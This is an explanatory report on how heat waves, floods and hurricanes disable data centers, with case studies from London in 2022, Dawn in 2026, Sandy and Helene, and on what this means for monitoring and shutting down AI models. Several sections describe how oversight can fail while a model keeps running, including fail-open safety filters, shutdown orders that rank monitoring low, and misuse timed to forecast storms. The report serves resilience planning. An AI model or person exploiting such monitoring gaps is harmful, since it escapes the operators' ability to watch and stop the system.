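# Physical climate risk to data centers and the continuity of AI oversight

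## How data centers fail in extreme weather and what AI oversight needs

A data center is a building that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies train and run their AI models in data centers, the largest of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Physical climate risk is the chance that weather and climate hazards damage a facility or interrupt its work. These hazards can be acute (sudden), such as floods, hurricanes, wildfires and tornadoes, or chronic, such as rising heat and water scarcity.

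When a data center stops, businesses lose sales and work, and companies that run advanced AI may also lose oversight of their models. The companies that run frontier models (the most capable models of their time) also run systems that monitor what those models do, and they employ people who can step in or switch a model off. These systems and people depend on electricity, cooling and networks, as the models do, so a storm could stop the model, its oversight, or both. No publicly known weather disaster has cut off the oversight of a frontier model while the model kept running, so the evidence has to come from outages of ordinary cloud services and from AI outages that had other causes.

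### From the grid to the outside air

A data center draws electricity from the public grid through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that can power the building for some minutes. If the grid fails, the batteries take over at once, diesel generators start, and a transfer switch connects the building to them. The site can then run as long as fuel keeps arriving.

In principle, then, a grid failure should never stop a data center, but the switch to backup power can fail. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and surveys data centers, does not count the grid as a primary cause of outages. For the institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators who had suffered a significant power-related outage to name up to three common causes. Of these operators, 39% named the UPS, 34% the transfer switch and 28% the generators.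 A grid failure can also disrupt the supply of diesel for the generators.

Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, which has to leave the building. Air or liquid carries it from the chips, usually to a chiller (a large refrigeration machine). The heat then passes to the outside air through radiators or by evaporating water in cooling towers. Some sites blow in outside air directly. In survey figures the institute presented at the *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) of ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, 67% of operators used chilled water and 24% used outside air, many alongside other methods.

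Pumps, fans and chillers also need electricity, so a power failure can become a cooling failure. A server stops at once without power, but according to the same presentation it lasts minutes without cooling. AI hardware leaves less time because it produces more heat in less space. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The institute's newer survey, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), found that 24% of operators now have some racks of 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19% a year earlier. Above that level, sites turn to liquid cooling, and even a brief interruption can force the AI chips to slow down or shut off (Robb, 2026, *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*).

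Operators guard against breakdowns with spare equipment. In the newer survey, 44% of respondents mostly had a full duplicate of their power equipment, and another 40% had one more unit than they needed. Spares work well when machines break one at a time, but they help much less in a common-cause failure, where one event disables several systems that the designers had counted as independent. For example, a flood can disable two generators in the same basement.

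### Where weather breaks the chain

Hot weather impairs the last step of cooling, in which chillers release heat into the outside air. The hotter that air is, the less heat each chiller can release and the more electricity it uses. Engineers size the equipment for a maximum outdoor temperature, above which the server hall starts to warm even if nothing has broken. The hot air affects every chiller on the site at once, including the spare. Two British heat outages illustrate these effects, one of cloud services in 2022 and one of a supercomputer in 2026.

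A heat wave can weaken a data center's cooling and its power supply at the same time, because everyone else's air conditioning strains the grid. *This summer's heat is a live stress test for data centers* (Bove, 2026) reports that during unusually hot weather in May 2026, the US Energy Department gave PJM, the grid operator that serves northern Virginia, emergency authority to cut power to data centers. In France, temperatures of 44.3°C forced nuclear plants to shut down.

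Floodwater closes roads and ruins switchgear, batteries and pumps, which often stand on the lowest floors because they are heavy. According to Bove's article, the Texas floods of 2025 forced data centers onto diesel generators and cut off repair crews. A site running on diesel needs fuel deliveries until crews can make repairs, but the fuel trucks depend on the same flooded roads.

Wind damages the lines leading to a data center more often than the building itself. It brings down power lines and the poles that carry fiber-optic cable, so a site can have full power and still lose its network connection. When large data centers sense a fault on the grid, such as a downed line, they tend to switch to their own batteries. If many switch together, demand on the grid drops sharply within moments. Robb cites sudden drops of about 1,500 megawatts, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation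 has documented at data centers and other large electronic loads. Drops of that size can disrupt the frequency and voltage of the whole grid, so equipment that protects one site may cause problems for its neighbors.

Water shortages affect data centers more slowly. A site with cooling towers has to keep replacing the water that evaporates. If the supply runs short or the authorities ration it, a site that also has dry cooling can switch to that, but dry cooling uses more electricity and performs worst on hot days. A site without dry cooling has to run fewer servers.

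Repairs after any of these events may take a long time. Donnellan and colleagues describe a global shortage of generators, transformers, switchgear and UPS systems. Some owners have bought second-hand equipment or parts from unproven suppliers, and the institute believes these purchases have contributed to several failures.

### Weather and climate

Climate change is a shift, over decades, in how often heat waves come and how hot they get. To connect a single weather event, such as one heat wave, with that shift, scientists carry out an attribution study, in which they estimate how likely such an event is in today's climate and how likely it would have been without human-caused warming. If a heat wave has a 2% chance of occurring in any year now and would have had a 0.2% chance without human-caused warming, that warming has made it ten times as likely.

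These studies deal with the weather event. Researchers rarely do one for a single outage, and it would be hard to do because an outage also depends on the age of the chillers, how well the staff maintained them, and the decisions people made that day. The evidence can usually support a weaker claim, that heat of this kind is becoming more common and that it was more than the cooling could handle on the day of the outage.

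### How often data centers fail

Outages have become less common per site. In 2020, 74% of operators in Uptime's annual survey said they had suffered an impactful outage in the previous three years. Donnellan and colleagues report that the share had fallen to 50% by 2025, and it was 47% in the spring 2026 survey. But the improvement has slowed, and about one outage in ten is still serious or severe.

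Power is the leading cause of outages, accounting for 45% of operators' most recent impactful ones in the 2025 survey, which the 2026 outage analysis draws on. ADMIN's *Cost and Power Availability Among Top Data Center Concerns* (2025) lists cooling second, at 14%. Power's share rose to 56% in the 2026 survey, but the 11-point difference could easily be chance, because only 96 operators answered the question in the first year and 85 in the second. The institute interprets the rise as probably a return to the usual level.

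These numbers don't show what share of outages were due to weather, because the survey sorts outages by the system that failed. A chiller that fails at 40°C counts as a cooling outage, and a flooded generator counts as a power outage. Not all operators plan for extreme weather. Only 55% of those who answered a question about their risk assessments said the assessments cover climate risk, compared with 80% for electrical systems.

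The total can also rise while the rate per site falls, because companies are building so many new sites. *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, from the trade publication DCD, reports such a rise based on a register of energy incidents.

There is little data on outages that affect AI in particular. In Uptime Institute's *Global Annual Data Center Survey 2025* (2025), 11% of 339 respondents said an outage had affected their AI training or inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The 2026 outage analysis mostly leaves out the new, very large AI sites because they have not been running for long. Donnellan and colleagues write that some of these sites were built quickly on designs like those of cryptocurrency mines, with fairly little backup, although more recent ones seem to have more.

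### Regions, zones and management services

Cloud companies, which rent out computing, protect their customers by spreading the work over several buildings. They group these buildings into regions, which are geographic areas such as Ireland or northern Virginia, and each region contains availability zones, which are sites with separate power and cooling. If one site fails, its work can move to another, a process called failover. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, once considered a single seamless worldwide network instead. Its engineers worried that errors would spread from region to region, according to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018), so AWS kept the regions separate.

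This works well against a fire or a broken chiller. It works less well against extreme weather, because the zones of one region usually lie within tens of kilometers of each other, and a heat wave or hurricane can cover them all. Failover to another region is possible only if someone has kept enough computers free there, which is expensive for AI work. Cruzes rates training as hard to move, because thousands of chips must work in step over very fast links, and inference as moderately easy, because a company can run copies of the model in several places. A regional disaster is therefore more likely to halt a training run than to take a widely deployed model out of service.

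Operators control all this through management services, which let them log in to, inspect, move and stop other systems. Engineers call these services the control plane and the running work the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that management services are more likely to fail because they have more components and depend on more other systems. AWS's *Static stability* describes the company's remedy, a design of the same name in which running systems keep their last known state and carry on as normal while the management services are down. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* likewise advises customers to set up spare capacity in advance, so that recovery does not depend on launching new machines during a failure.

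This design keeps work running when the management services fail, which suits a shop or a bank but can be a problem for AI oversight. Changes, including stopping a machine, go through those services. If they fail, a model can keep answering requests after its operators have lost the usual means of stopping it, even if nobody has made a mistake.

Spreading the work over zones does not solve the problem if all the zones share one login system. In October 2025 a software defect at AWS, unrelated to weather, produced wrong entries in an internal address directory, and the failure spread to thousands of companies. Analysts at theCUBE Research concluded that availability zones had worked as intended, but that they are meant to absorb physical failures and offer no defense when a shared management service fails.

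### What oversight needs

AI oversight has three functions. Monitoring means watching a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs and actions. Incident response means finding out what has gone wrong and containing it. Shutdown means being able to stop the system. Oversight continuity means that all three keep working for as long as the system runs.

| | Monitoring | Incident response | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
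| Computing | Servers that store and analyze the model's activity, often with a second AI model to read it | Logs, dashboards and the staff's own messaging tools | Little beyond a management service that accepts the stop command |
| Network | A link from the model's site to the monitoring site | Links among the responders, and from them to the model's site | A path to every site where a copy runs |
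| Credentials | Permission to read the logs | Administrator logins, and a login service that works | The right to stop the system, in more than one person's hands |
| Staff | Someone on call to read the alerts | Engineers who know the system | Someone with the authority to decide, and someone able to act |
| Physical access | Rarely | Sometimes, to inspect or replace equipment | The last resort: a person on site who can cut the power |

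Monitoring needs the most computing of the oversight functions, so a loss of power or cooling affects it first. Shutdown needs very little, but it has to reach every copy of the model. Its last resort, switching machines off by hand, is least reliable in bad weather. A storm that cuts the fiber may also close the road to the site, leaving the operator unable to shut the model down either remotely or manually. The staff may also have been told to evacuate.

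### Four combinations

In any outage, the model and its oversight can each keep running or stop. That gives four combinations:

- Both run. The backups worked, or the failure was elsewhere.
- Both stop. Users lose the service, which may be serious for a hospital or a bank, but no AI system is acting unwatched.
- The model stops and oversight runs. Staff can see what happened and decide when to restart.
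- The model runs and oversight stops. The system keeps acting, and nobody can see it properly, correct it or turn it off.

The last case is the dangerous one because it is the only one in which a model runs unmonitored. This could easily happen if a company pays for standby copies of its model in three regions, because customers leave when the service is down, but keeps its monitoring in one, because customers don't notice when monitoring fails. If a flood shut down that region, the model would switch to another region and run there without monitoring.

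The risk from a gap in monitoring depends on the model and on how long the gap lasts. A customer-service chatbot left unmonitored for ten minutes will probably do no harm, but an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) with access to other companies' systems could do serious harm in two days. Forecasters also announce hurricanes days ahead, so anyone who wanted to misuse a model while monitoring was down could prepare for it.

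An outage that stops an AI model may not end the danger, because the model's agents can leave tasks half-finished or still scheduled in other people's systems. For example, an agent might be moving a firm's customer records to a new database, copying them in batches and deleting the originals as it goes. If the agent's data center loses power halfway through, the firm has two incomplete databases and perhaps no note of which records went where. If the agent has also scheduled a job on the firm's own servers to delete the old database at midnight, that job will still run. Incident responders need working logs and logins to find the unfinished work and cancel pending jobs while the model is off.

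Designers can settle part of this in advance by deciding what happens when a safety check stops responding. Suppose a company passes every request to its model through a filter that looks for attempts to build a weapon, and the filter's servers overheat. If the system fails open, requests reach the model unchecked. This keeps the service up for the great majority of users, who have no interest in weapons, but leaves the model unguarded. If the system fails closed, the model refuses every request until the filter is back, which turns the fourth combination into the second, where both stop. Failing closed protects only against the loss of checks that a request must pass first. Monitoring that reads the logs an hour later can fail without blocking anything, unless someone has built the model's servers to halt when the monitoring stops.

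## Heat in Britain: the London cloud outages of 2022 and the Dawn supercomputer in 2026

On 19 July 2022 the temperature in London reached 40.3°C, above the previous British record of 38.7°C, and cooling failed at data centers belonging to Google, Oracle and the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas'. Four days earlier, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, had issued its first red warning for exceptional heat, according to the trust's *Review of the Guy's and St Thomas' IT Critical Incident* (2023).

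### Why cooling fails on the hottest days

A chiller moves heat with a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature. The refrigerant boils as it takes up heat from the building. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the air outside, and the vapor passes through a condenser, a set of coils with fans, where it gives off its heat and turns back into liquid. Heat flows only from hot to cold, and the flow is roughly proportional to the difference in temperature:

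heat released ≈ K × (refrigerant temperature − outside air temperature)

K depends on the size of the coils and the strength of the airflow. Suppose the refrigerant condenses at 50°C. When the outside air is 32°C, the difference is 18 degrees. When the air is 40°C, the difference is 10 degrees, and the condenser releases only 56% as much heat. To release as much heat as before, the compressor has to bring the refrigerant to 58°C. That takes higher pressure and more electricity, and the electricity becomes heat that has to leave through the same coils. If the pressure goes too high, a safety switch turns the compressor off. The unit then stops cooling, and the other units have to take over its share in the same hot air.

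Hot weather also limits other ways of cooling a site. Rees notes in *Europe's data centres face a double heat test* that a site has fewer hours in which it can cool itself with outside air, and that humidity can restrict evaporative cooling. A site can also run short of electricity even when the grid is working normally, because its power allowance is fixed and any extra power for the chillers leaves less for the servers. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers through Cooling, Energy Storage* (2026) proposes a control system called ComputeAmp, which would use stored water for evaporative cooling at such times, along with batteries and rescheduled work. This frees power for computing, but only where there is water to spare.

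### Google and Oracle

Google's London region has three availability zones, and the incident began in a single data center in one of them. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) first attributed the incident to two separate chiller failures and the hot weather. The final report describes a "simultaneous failure of multiple, redundant cooling systems" combined with the extreme heat. The spares failed together with the units they were meant to replace, so this was a common-cause failure, and the heat is the obvious candidate for the cause. But Google was still analyzing why the chillers had failed when it published the report.

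At 14:33 London time, engineers received an alert about two cooling systems. At 16:06 they began stopping preemptible virtual machines, which are shares of a server that Google rents out cheaply on the condition that it may stop them at any time. They stopped 42% of these across the region, partly to cool the building and partly to make room in the other two zones for work that had to move. This was not enough, and at 18:05, fearing a longer outage and damaged hardware, they decided to switch off the servers in the data center, which held about 35% of the zone's virtual machines.

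They repaired the cooling by 22:13, about four hours later. Google Cloud counts 18 hours and 23 minutes from the power-down until it restored its services, and 35 hours and 15 minutes until the last group of affected customers was back. Engineers had to start the underlying services in a careful order and, for a small number of machines, correct conflicting records by hand.

Much of the damage outside the failed building came from the response to the heat. At the start of the incident, engineers trying to steer Google's internal traffic away from the overheating zone mistakenly steered it away from all three zones. Until they corrected this at 20:35, some storage services could not reach any copy of certain files, although they keep copies in several zones to guard against such failures. London was also the only Google region still using an old method of deciding where copies go, which had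 allowed both copies of some files to end up in storage clusters that a problem at a single data center could disable.

| Service | What customers lost | London time | Reason Google gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| File storage | 24% of projects in the region had trouble reading existing files | 15:18–16:54 | Misdirected traffic and badly placed copies |
| Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys | Access to secrets that customers kept only in London | 15:29–16:46 | Its London servers were in the affected data center |
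| Disks copied across zones | 17% of customers had errors when creating, deleting, attaching or detaching them | 15:18–21:40 | Side effect of the emergency measures |
| New disks in the two healthy zones | 48% of customers could not create any | 18:23–19:36 | Emergency measures |

Some customers had paid for a standby copy of their database in another zone, but 31% of these databases whose main copy was in the failed zone could not switch over. Vertex AI online prediction, Google's product for running customers' AI models, returned more errors than usual for just over five hours.

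The Secret Manager failure matters most for oversight. It lasted just over an hour, but some programs in the region could not start new copies of themselves during the outage, in part because they could not fetch their keys. An emergency tool that has to fetch an administrator's key before it can stop a model would have had the same problem. Google also had to manually resolve a few requests to delete virtual machines that had gone missing in the outage. Still, most machines in the two healthy zones kept running, as did some management services, including those for groups of programs spread over several zones.

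The order of Google's shutdown also matters for oversight. Log analysis can usually wait, so it suits cheap preemptible machines. A company that ran its AI model on ordinary machines and its log analysis on preemptible ones could have lost part of its monitoring at 16:06, two hours before Google switched off the building. It could not have started new preemptible machines in the healthy zones until 21:50. A model running in one of those zones would have kept answering requests throughout. There is no evidence that this happened to anyone in 2022, but a company could have exposed itself to this risk just by choosing preemptible machines to save money.

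Oracle published much less. On its status page, it attributed a problem with part of the cooling at its London data center to "unseasonal temperatures". TechRadar's *Oracle and Google data centres taken down by UK heatwave* reports that Oracle switched off "non-critical hardware", but the disruption still affected networking, computing and two kinds of storage, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). Oracle didn't explain in its notices how it decided which hardware was non-critical. An AI company making that decision would need to know which servers monitor its AI systems.

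After the outage, Google promised to audit its cooling equipment worldwide and find ways to reduce heat in stages, so that it would have to shut down whole buildings less often. It has had cooling failures since, including one that stopped three services in a Dutch zone in July 2026 (Google Cloud, 2026). That one began at about two in the morning local time, and a cooling failure alone does not show that the weather was hot.

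### Two hospital data centers that backed each other up

Guy's and St Thomas' runs several London hospitals. In 2022 it had 371 older IT systems in two data centers less than two miles apart, one at Guy's Hospital and one at St Thomas' Hospital. If one data center failed, the other was supposed to take over.

Each site had a known weakness. The firm that serviced the cooling at Guy's said the units were designed for outside air of 32°C, although they had coped with 38°C in 2019. They were near the end of their life, and in March 2022 a manager had asked for £195,000 to replace them. The request was still under review in July. At St Thomas' the condensers could work in air of up to 45°C, but they stood in a covered space under a building and drew in some of their own hot exhaust, so their intake air was hotter than the forecast temperature. An inspection in 2018 had recommended moving them.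 The trust improved the airflow instead, partly because it needed the proposed new location during the Covid pandemic.

Staff prepared for the heat. Hosing overheated condensers with cold water can cool them, and the infrastructure team learned by email on 15 July that this might be necessary at St Thomas'. The email did not mention Guy's, which had never had trouble. On the day, a broken connector delayed the hosing at St Thomas', and staff at Guy's struggled to find a water supply on the roof.

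At Guy's, the first alert came at 11:29, when the room was at 26°C. A cooling unit cut out at 12:18 because of high pressure, and 17 more cutouts followed. Staff started a controlled shutdown of the equipment at 13:34, and the room reached 50.3°C at 14:16. They had planned to move the work to St Thomas', but disks were already failing there. St Thomas' never went above 36.2°C, within the 40°C limit for its equipment. The trust could not establish how much the heat, the very dry air and the age of the equipment each contributed to the failures. Each group of 20 to 22 disks could survive the loss of two, but more than two failed.

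The failure also cut off the monitoring used by the people managing it. At 13:28 they lost the connection to the system that monitored temperatures at St Thomas'. That system ran on the storage network that was about to fail. By 14:16 failures in the same disks and their controllers had also stopped the email alerts. This is the clearest case from that day of monitoring failing along with what it monitored. A company that stores an AI model's activity logs on the same storage as the model has the same weakness, though a storage failure would probably stop both the model and the logging.

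Responsibility was also split among many parties. The trust's IT department was responsible for cooling, the contractor ATOS managed much of the equipment, and other firms serviced the air conditioning and monitored some of the storage. ATOS received an automatic warning of 43°C on a shelf of equipment at 13:06 and first emailed the trust about it at 13:33.

Doctors and nurses lost access to medical records, electronic prescriptions, the test-ordering system and their clinical notes. Faults also affected the phones, the remote-access system and the intranet, which the trust would normally have used to explain the problem. One employee working from home at first blamed the home internet connection. At 17:45 the trust announced that it was moving to what it called a "Paper Hospital". Staff wrote notes and orders by hand and asked patients and relatives about medical histories, knowing that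 these accounts could leave out something essential. Other hospitals took some of the patients who needed heart surgery, vascular surgery or transplants.

The trust also provided less care in the two weeks when its main patient systems were down, carrying out 68% of the diagnostic tests and admitting 71% of the planned surgical patients that would have been normal for July. Both rooms were back at normal temperatures by 17:20 on the first day, and the Guy's data center was working again the next morning, but electronic prescribing did not return until 29 July. Some of the recovery instructions were on a damaged server at St Thomas', and few people understood the old systems in detail.

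The review found one case of moderate harm and 20 of low harm. In the moderate case, surgeons could not perform a pancreas transplant because staff could not have safely monitored the patient's blood results afterwards. The patient later had a successful transplant. These numbers are small for such a large failure, and some harm may have gone unrecorded because staff filed fewer incident reports than usual during the outage. However, the investigators also reviewed deaths, complaints and unplanned admissions to critical care, and found nothing worse.

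The hospitals could keep working on paper because a doctor can still examine a patient when the computers are down. A busy AI model receives too many requests for people to read, so monitoring at that scale has no manual fallback. But an AI company that has lost most of its monitoring could adopt the trust's other measure and accept only as many requests as its remaining staff and systems can check.

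### How fast a server room heats up

People at Guy's had more than two hours between the first alert and the start of the shutdown. A simple calculation suggests they should have had seconds. Suppose the servers in a room release 1 megawatt of heat into 1,000 cubic meters of air, and nothing else in the room absorbs any of it. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, and warming a kilogram of air by 1°C takes about 1,000 joules. One megawatt is 1,000,000 joules per second, so the air warms by

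1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.2 × 1,000) ≈ 0.8°C per second

At that rate a room at 25°C would reach 45°C in 24 seconds.

In practice the metal of the servers, the concrete and the water in the pipes also absorb heat, and warming them takes far more heat than warming the air. Suppose the megawatt comes from 100 racks of 10 kilowatts each, and each rack weighs a tonne. Warming a kilogram of metal by one degree takes roughly 500 joules, so warming all the racks by one degree takes 50 million joules, compared with only 1.2 million for the air. If the racks and the air warm together, the temperature rises by about 1.2°C per minute and goes from 25°C to 45°C in 17 minutes. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the air warms faster than the metal. However, cooling rarely stops all at once, which slows the warming.

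The room at Guy's warmed at roughly this rate, from 45°C at 14:10 to 50.3°C at 14:16, or a little under 1°C per minute. The comparison is rough because Guy's and St Thomas' does not give the room's power or volume, and by then staff had started to shut down equipment and hose the condensers.

Dense AI racks heat a room faster because they have less metal to absorb the same heat. If the megawatt comes from 10 racks of 100 kilowatts, each weighing 1.5 tonnes, the room warms by about 7°C per minute and reaches 45°C in about three minutes. The chips can overheat even sooner. *Introducing Brazos*, by two Google engineers (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026), reports that the newest AI chips often exceed 1,000 watts each, too much for standard air cooling. If such a chip sits under a half-kilogram copper plate and the liquid in the plate stops flowing, the plate warms by about 5°C per second, and the chip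 has to slow down or switch itself off within seconds.

Liquid cooling also leaves a data center dependent on the weather. Brazos, the system in the article's title, is a closed liquid loop inside a rack, which lets Google put these chips in older, air-cooled buildings. It passes heat from the liquid to the air in the room, so the building's cooling still has to move that heat outside.

The amount of heat also depends on what the chips are doing. According to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026), a rack can look stable by the usual measures and still be so close to its limit that a small burst of work pushes it over. The paper counts a rack as stable only if its temperature is within a set margin of the target and is changing slowly. It proposes that operators track how long a rack takes to settle after a new job starts and how likely it is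 to hit its limit in the next few minutes. On a hot day, when the cooling system has little spare capacity, the same amount of work is more likely to push a rack to its limit.

With three minutes instead of two hours, nobody has time to discuss what to switch off first, so software has to shut servers down in an order that people chose in advance. If that order ranks servers by how soon customers would notice an outage, monitoring will shut down before the model does. An AWS data center overheated in May 2026, so the problem is not limited to old equipment or hospitals.

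### How much more cooling a warmer climate requires

Engineers usually choose a data center's cooling based on past weather, but the building may run for decades as the climate warms. Google has built a forecasting system called Prometheus to estimate how much cooling a site will need over its lifetime, and has applied it to 30 working sites. *Are Data Centers Ready for the Future of Heat?* (Miller, 2026) reports that, to stay as reliable as they are today, these sites will need 11% more cooling capacity on average, and the least prepared will need up to 48% more.

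The average is manageable, but failures happen at sites that are worse than average. About 12% of the sites already exceed their design temperatures so often that Google considers upgrades necessary soon. According to Miller, 30% of the sites don't have enough deferrable work (work that can wait) to reduce their heat sufficiently in an emergency. That figure is even more relevant to the events of 2022, when Google tried stopping deferrable work in London at 16:06 and still had to shut the building down two hours later. AI operators can pause a training run by saving its progress and resuming later, but they can't pause live monitoring unless they also stop the model.

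These figures come from one company's sites, and Google can afford better cooling than most. A hospital with condensers in a covered yard might need much more than 11%. An average over many cities is also a poor guide to a single building. London, for example, ranks low in a 2026 assessment of climate risk to data centers, yet three operators lost cooling there on the same day.

A study led by Christina Karamperidou of the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa offers some independent support for planning around extremes. It compared past and projected heat and humidity around the world. According to the University of Kansas' *Rising heat, humidity threatens cheaper AI data center cooling methods*, the study found that one of the cheapest ways to cool data centers may become less available, and that in several regions the worst days are getting worse faster than the average day. In those regions,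 a site that adds cooling capacity in line with average warming would fall behind on the worst days.

### The Dawn supercomputer

In June 2026 Western Europe had its hottest June on record, 3.05°C above the 1991–2020 average, according to Rees. Britain set a June temperature record of nearly 37°C in the last full week of the month. On 27 June, at the end of that week, the University of Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer shut down, and it stayed down until 6 July.

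An upgrade of Dawn's cooling was already under way when the heat came. The same had happened at Guy's four years earlier, where the people in charge knew the cooling needed work but had not finished it. Forecasters can warn of a heat wave about a week ahead, which is enough time to arrange a stopgap such as a hose but not to install a chiller.

Dawn is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that British researchers can use for AI. Nothing public shows that Dawn's shutdown in June 2026 delayed any tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In November 2023, the government promised its AI safety team priority access to the resource, but that does not show that the institute relies on these machines or was running anything on Dawn at the time of the shutdown.

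Such an evaluator would lose more on some kinds of test than on others. It needs fairly little computing power of its own to test a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because it sends requests to the company. It needs far more to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, or to train models for experiments. If it had two weeks to examine an open-weight model on Dawn before advising ministers, a shutdown as long as this one would take up more than half that time. The work might move to Isambard-AI in Bristol, the resource's larger machine, if there was room, but Bristol and Cambridge are close enough for one heat wave to cover both.

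## Hurricanes and floods: Sandy in New York and Helene in Asheville

Hurricane Sandy reached New York on the evening of 29 October 2012 and pushed seawater into the streets and basements of lower Manhattan. At about 7 p.m. the electricity company, Con Edison, switched off the area's power to protect its own and its customers' equipment from the flood. The data centers there moved to generator power as planned. Some shut down within hours, even though their servers and generators were many floors above the water.

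### Dry generators and flooded pumps

One of these data centers belonged to Datagram, a hosting company whose customers included Gawker and BuzzFeed. Its servers were on the 25th floor of 33 Whitehall Street and its generator was on the 31st. Staff had tested the generators and felt confident, according to Data Center Knowledge's *After Sandy* (2012). But the diesel fuel was in the basement, because after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the city had limited how high in a building anyone could store it.

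Alex Reppen, Datagram's founder, used to show visitors the spare fuel tanks and the spare pumps, which had separate power sources. In DCD's *Reliving Sandy*, he recalls that water came through the street gratings hard enough to rip the tanks' bolts out of the concrete. The spares were in the same basement, so the flood disabled them too.

The power cut had left the streets completely dark, and Reppen and three colleagues couldn't see the water from the building's 25th floor. DCD reports that they learned of the flood only after they checked the generator, found no fuel pressure and went down to a lobby under about five feet of water. An AI incident team in that building would not have known what was about to fail either. A water sensor beside the pumps, or a call from a colleague watching the news in another city, could have given them some warning.

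Datagram was down for four days. Salt water ruins electrical equipment faster than fresh water, so crews had to pump out the building and then check the wiring before they could connect anything. The city and Con Edison would not let anyone park a generator on the street until the pumping was over. The flood had also destroyed the bottom of the building's riser, the heavy electrical line that runs up through the floors, and Datagram had to run a new one up 25 floors. One of its street generators then failed because the fuel was dirty. The company ran on diesel for three months, which cost about $10,000 a day, or three to four times its normal electricity bill.

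Reppen says many data centers in Manhattan kept running because they had rooftop fuel tanks installed before the city's rule. A New York University hospital that evacuated its patients during the storm may have had a failure similar to Datagram's. According to one account in IEEE Spectrum's *Rule No 1 for Hurricanes*, the hospital had a generator on the roof, but water flooded the pump that supplied it. The accounts conflict, and a hospital spokesperson defended the backup system.

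A generator also needs working switchgear, the equipment that routes and interrupts the current. At one site in the flood zone, staff used high-capacity pumps for two hours to keep the water about an inch below the switchgear, and were ready to shut everything down (FacilitiesNet, 2013). In a survey reported by the same source, 24 data centers said they had shut down because of Sandy and the weather that followed. Few operators spoke publicly about their failures, so the famous cases may not be typical. Of 164 survey respondents, 54% had no plans to improve the reliability of their buildings after Sandy.

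### Diesel by the bucket

Peer 1, another hosting company, had a data center at 75 Broad Street, less than 200 yards from Datagram. *How do you get hundreds of gallons of fuel up 17 stories?* (Thibodeau, 2012) describes how it stayed online. Its generator burned up to 40 gallons an hour, so the 20,000-gallon tank in the basement would have lasted about three weeks. With the pumps under water, the generator had only a small tank beside it, which held about six hours of fuel when full. Staff had no good way to measure how much was left.

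Peer 1's staff first tried moving 55-gallon drums of fuel up the stairs on hand trucks, one flight at a time. That was too slow, so they formed a line on the stairs and passed up five-gallon containers. Customers, including the head of the web publisher Squarespace, and some hired day laborers joined in. At full consumption the generator needed eight containers an hour, and they kept passing up fuel for 60 hours. Peer 1 also turned off its air conditioning to save fuel and let the room warm up. Internap, a provider in the same building, went offline.

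Peer 1 was also lucky. It ran a single generator for ten days, and Michael Mazzei, who managed the data center, told DCD that one clogged fuel filter would have made the whole effort useless. Reppen thought carrying diesel up the stairs was a stupid risk. Mazzei would do it again in the same situation, but not today, because most customers now spread their work over several data centers.

Nobody could carry enough fuel by hand for a large AI data center. Peer 1's site had a capacity of 400 kilowatts. At the same ratio of fuel to power, a 100-megawatt site would burn about 10,000 gallons an hour, roughly a full tanker truck. But the servers that monitor an AI model might need only a small part of that power. If they had their own small generator, the fuel that runs a 100-megawatt site for two days could run one megawatt of monitoring for about 200 days. This monitoring would be useful if copies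 of the model were still running in other regions.

Trucks were also hard to get. Staff from the network company zColo stood outside 60 Hudson Street and begged drivers delivering to other buildings to leave them some fuel. At 111 Eighth Avenue, which had plenty of fuel, air got into the fuel pumps of a generator that zColo shared with the data center company Equinix. Equinix, which controlled the generator, reduced the load to keep it running. As a result, zColo lost part of its cooling, and its room went above 100°F (38°C). Its staff opened windows, set up fans and shut down some equipment.

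zColo's head of engineering thought Equinix had probably made the right decision. Still, an AI company that rents space for its monitoring servers could find itself in zColo's position, with another company deciding how much cooling those servers get. It would need to agree on the priorities before a storm.

### When the phones fail

Fallen trees and a gasoline shortage kept staff and supplies away from many sites, according to speakers at an industry conference that Data Center Knowledge covered. Peer 1 sent extra staff from Virginia, who had to drive because flights were hard to get.

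Sandy also disrupted communications. The phones at 75 Broad Street were dead and mobile phones did not connect, so people came to Peer 1 to make calls and used its open Wi-Fi to send emails. Water flooded two important telephone exchanges in lower Manhattan. New York City's *A Stronger, More Resilient New York* listed the placement of critical telecommunications facilities in flood-prone areas among the weaknesses Sandy had exposed. A city technology official described persistent phone and network outages at city agencies that relied on private companies, but said the radio and data networks the city ran itself performed remarkably well.

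These failures could prevent an AI company from shutting down a model if it requires two people to approve the shutdown, a common safeguard against mistakes and malice. If both approvers live in lower Manhattan and their phones are dead, neither can shut the model down, even if one of them has a working connection to it. The company could avoid this by naming a second pair of approvers in another region. Satellite phones would also help, if the approvers kept them at home and charged.

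### A climate archive without water

Hurricane Helene took a data center in Asheville, North Carolina, offline for a month in 2024, even though it had electricity. The data center belongs to the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI), which keeps the climate records of NOAA, the US agency for weather and the oceans. NCEI moved to Asheville from New Orleans in the 1950s, partly because people considered the area's climate safe, according to WFAE's *World's largest environmental data center remains offline after Helene* (2024).

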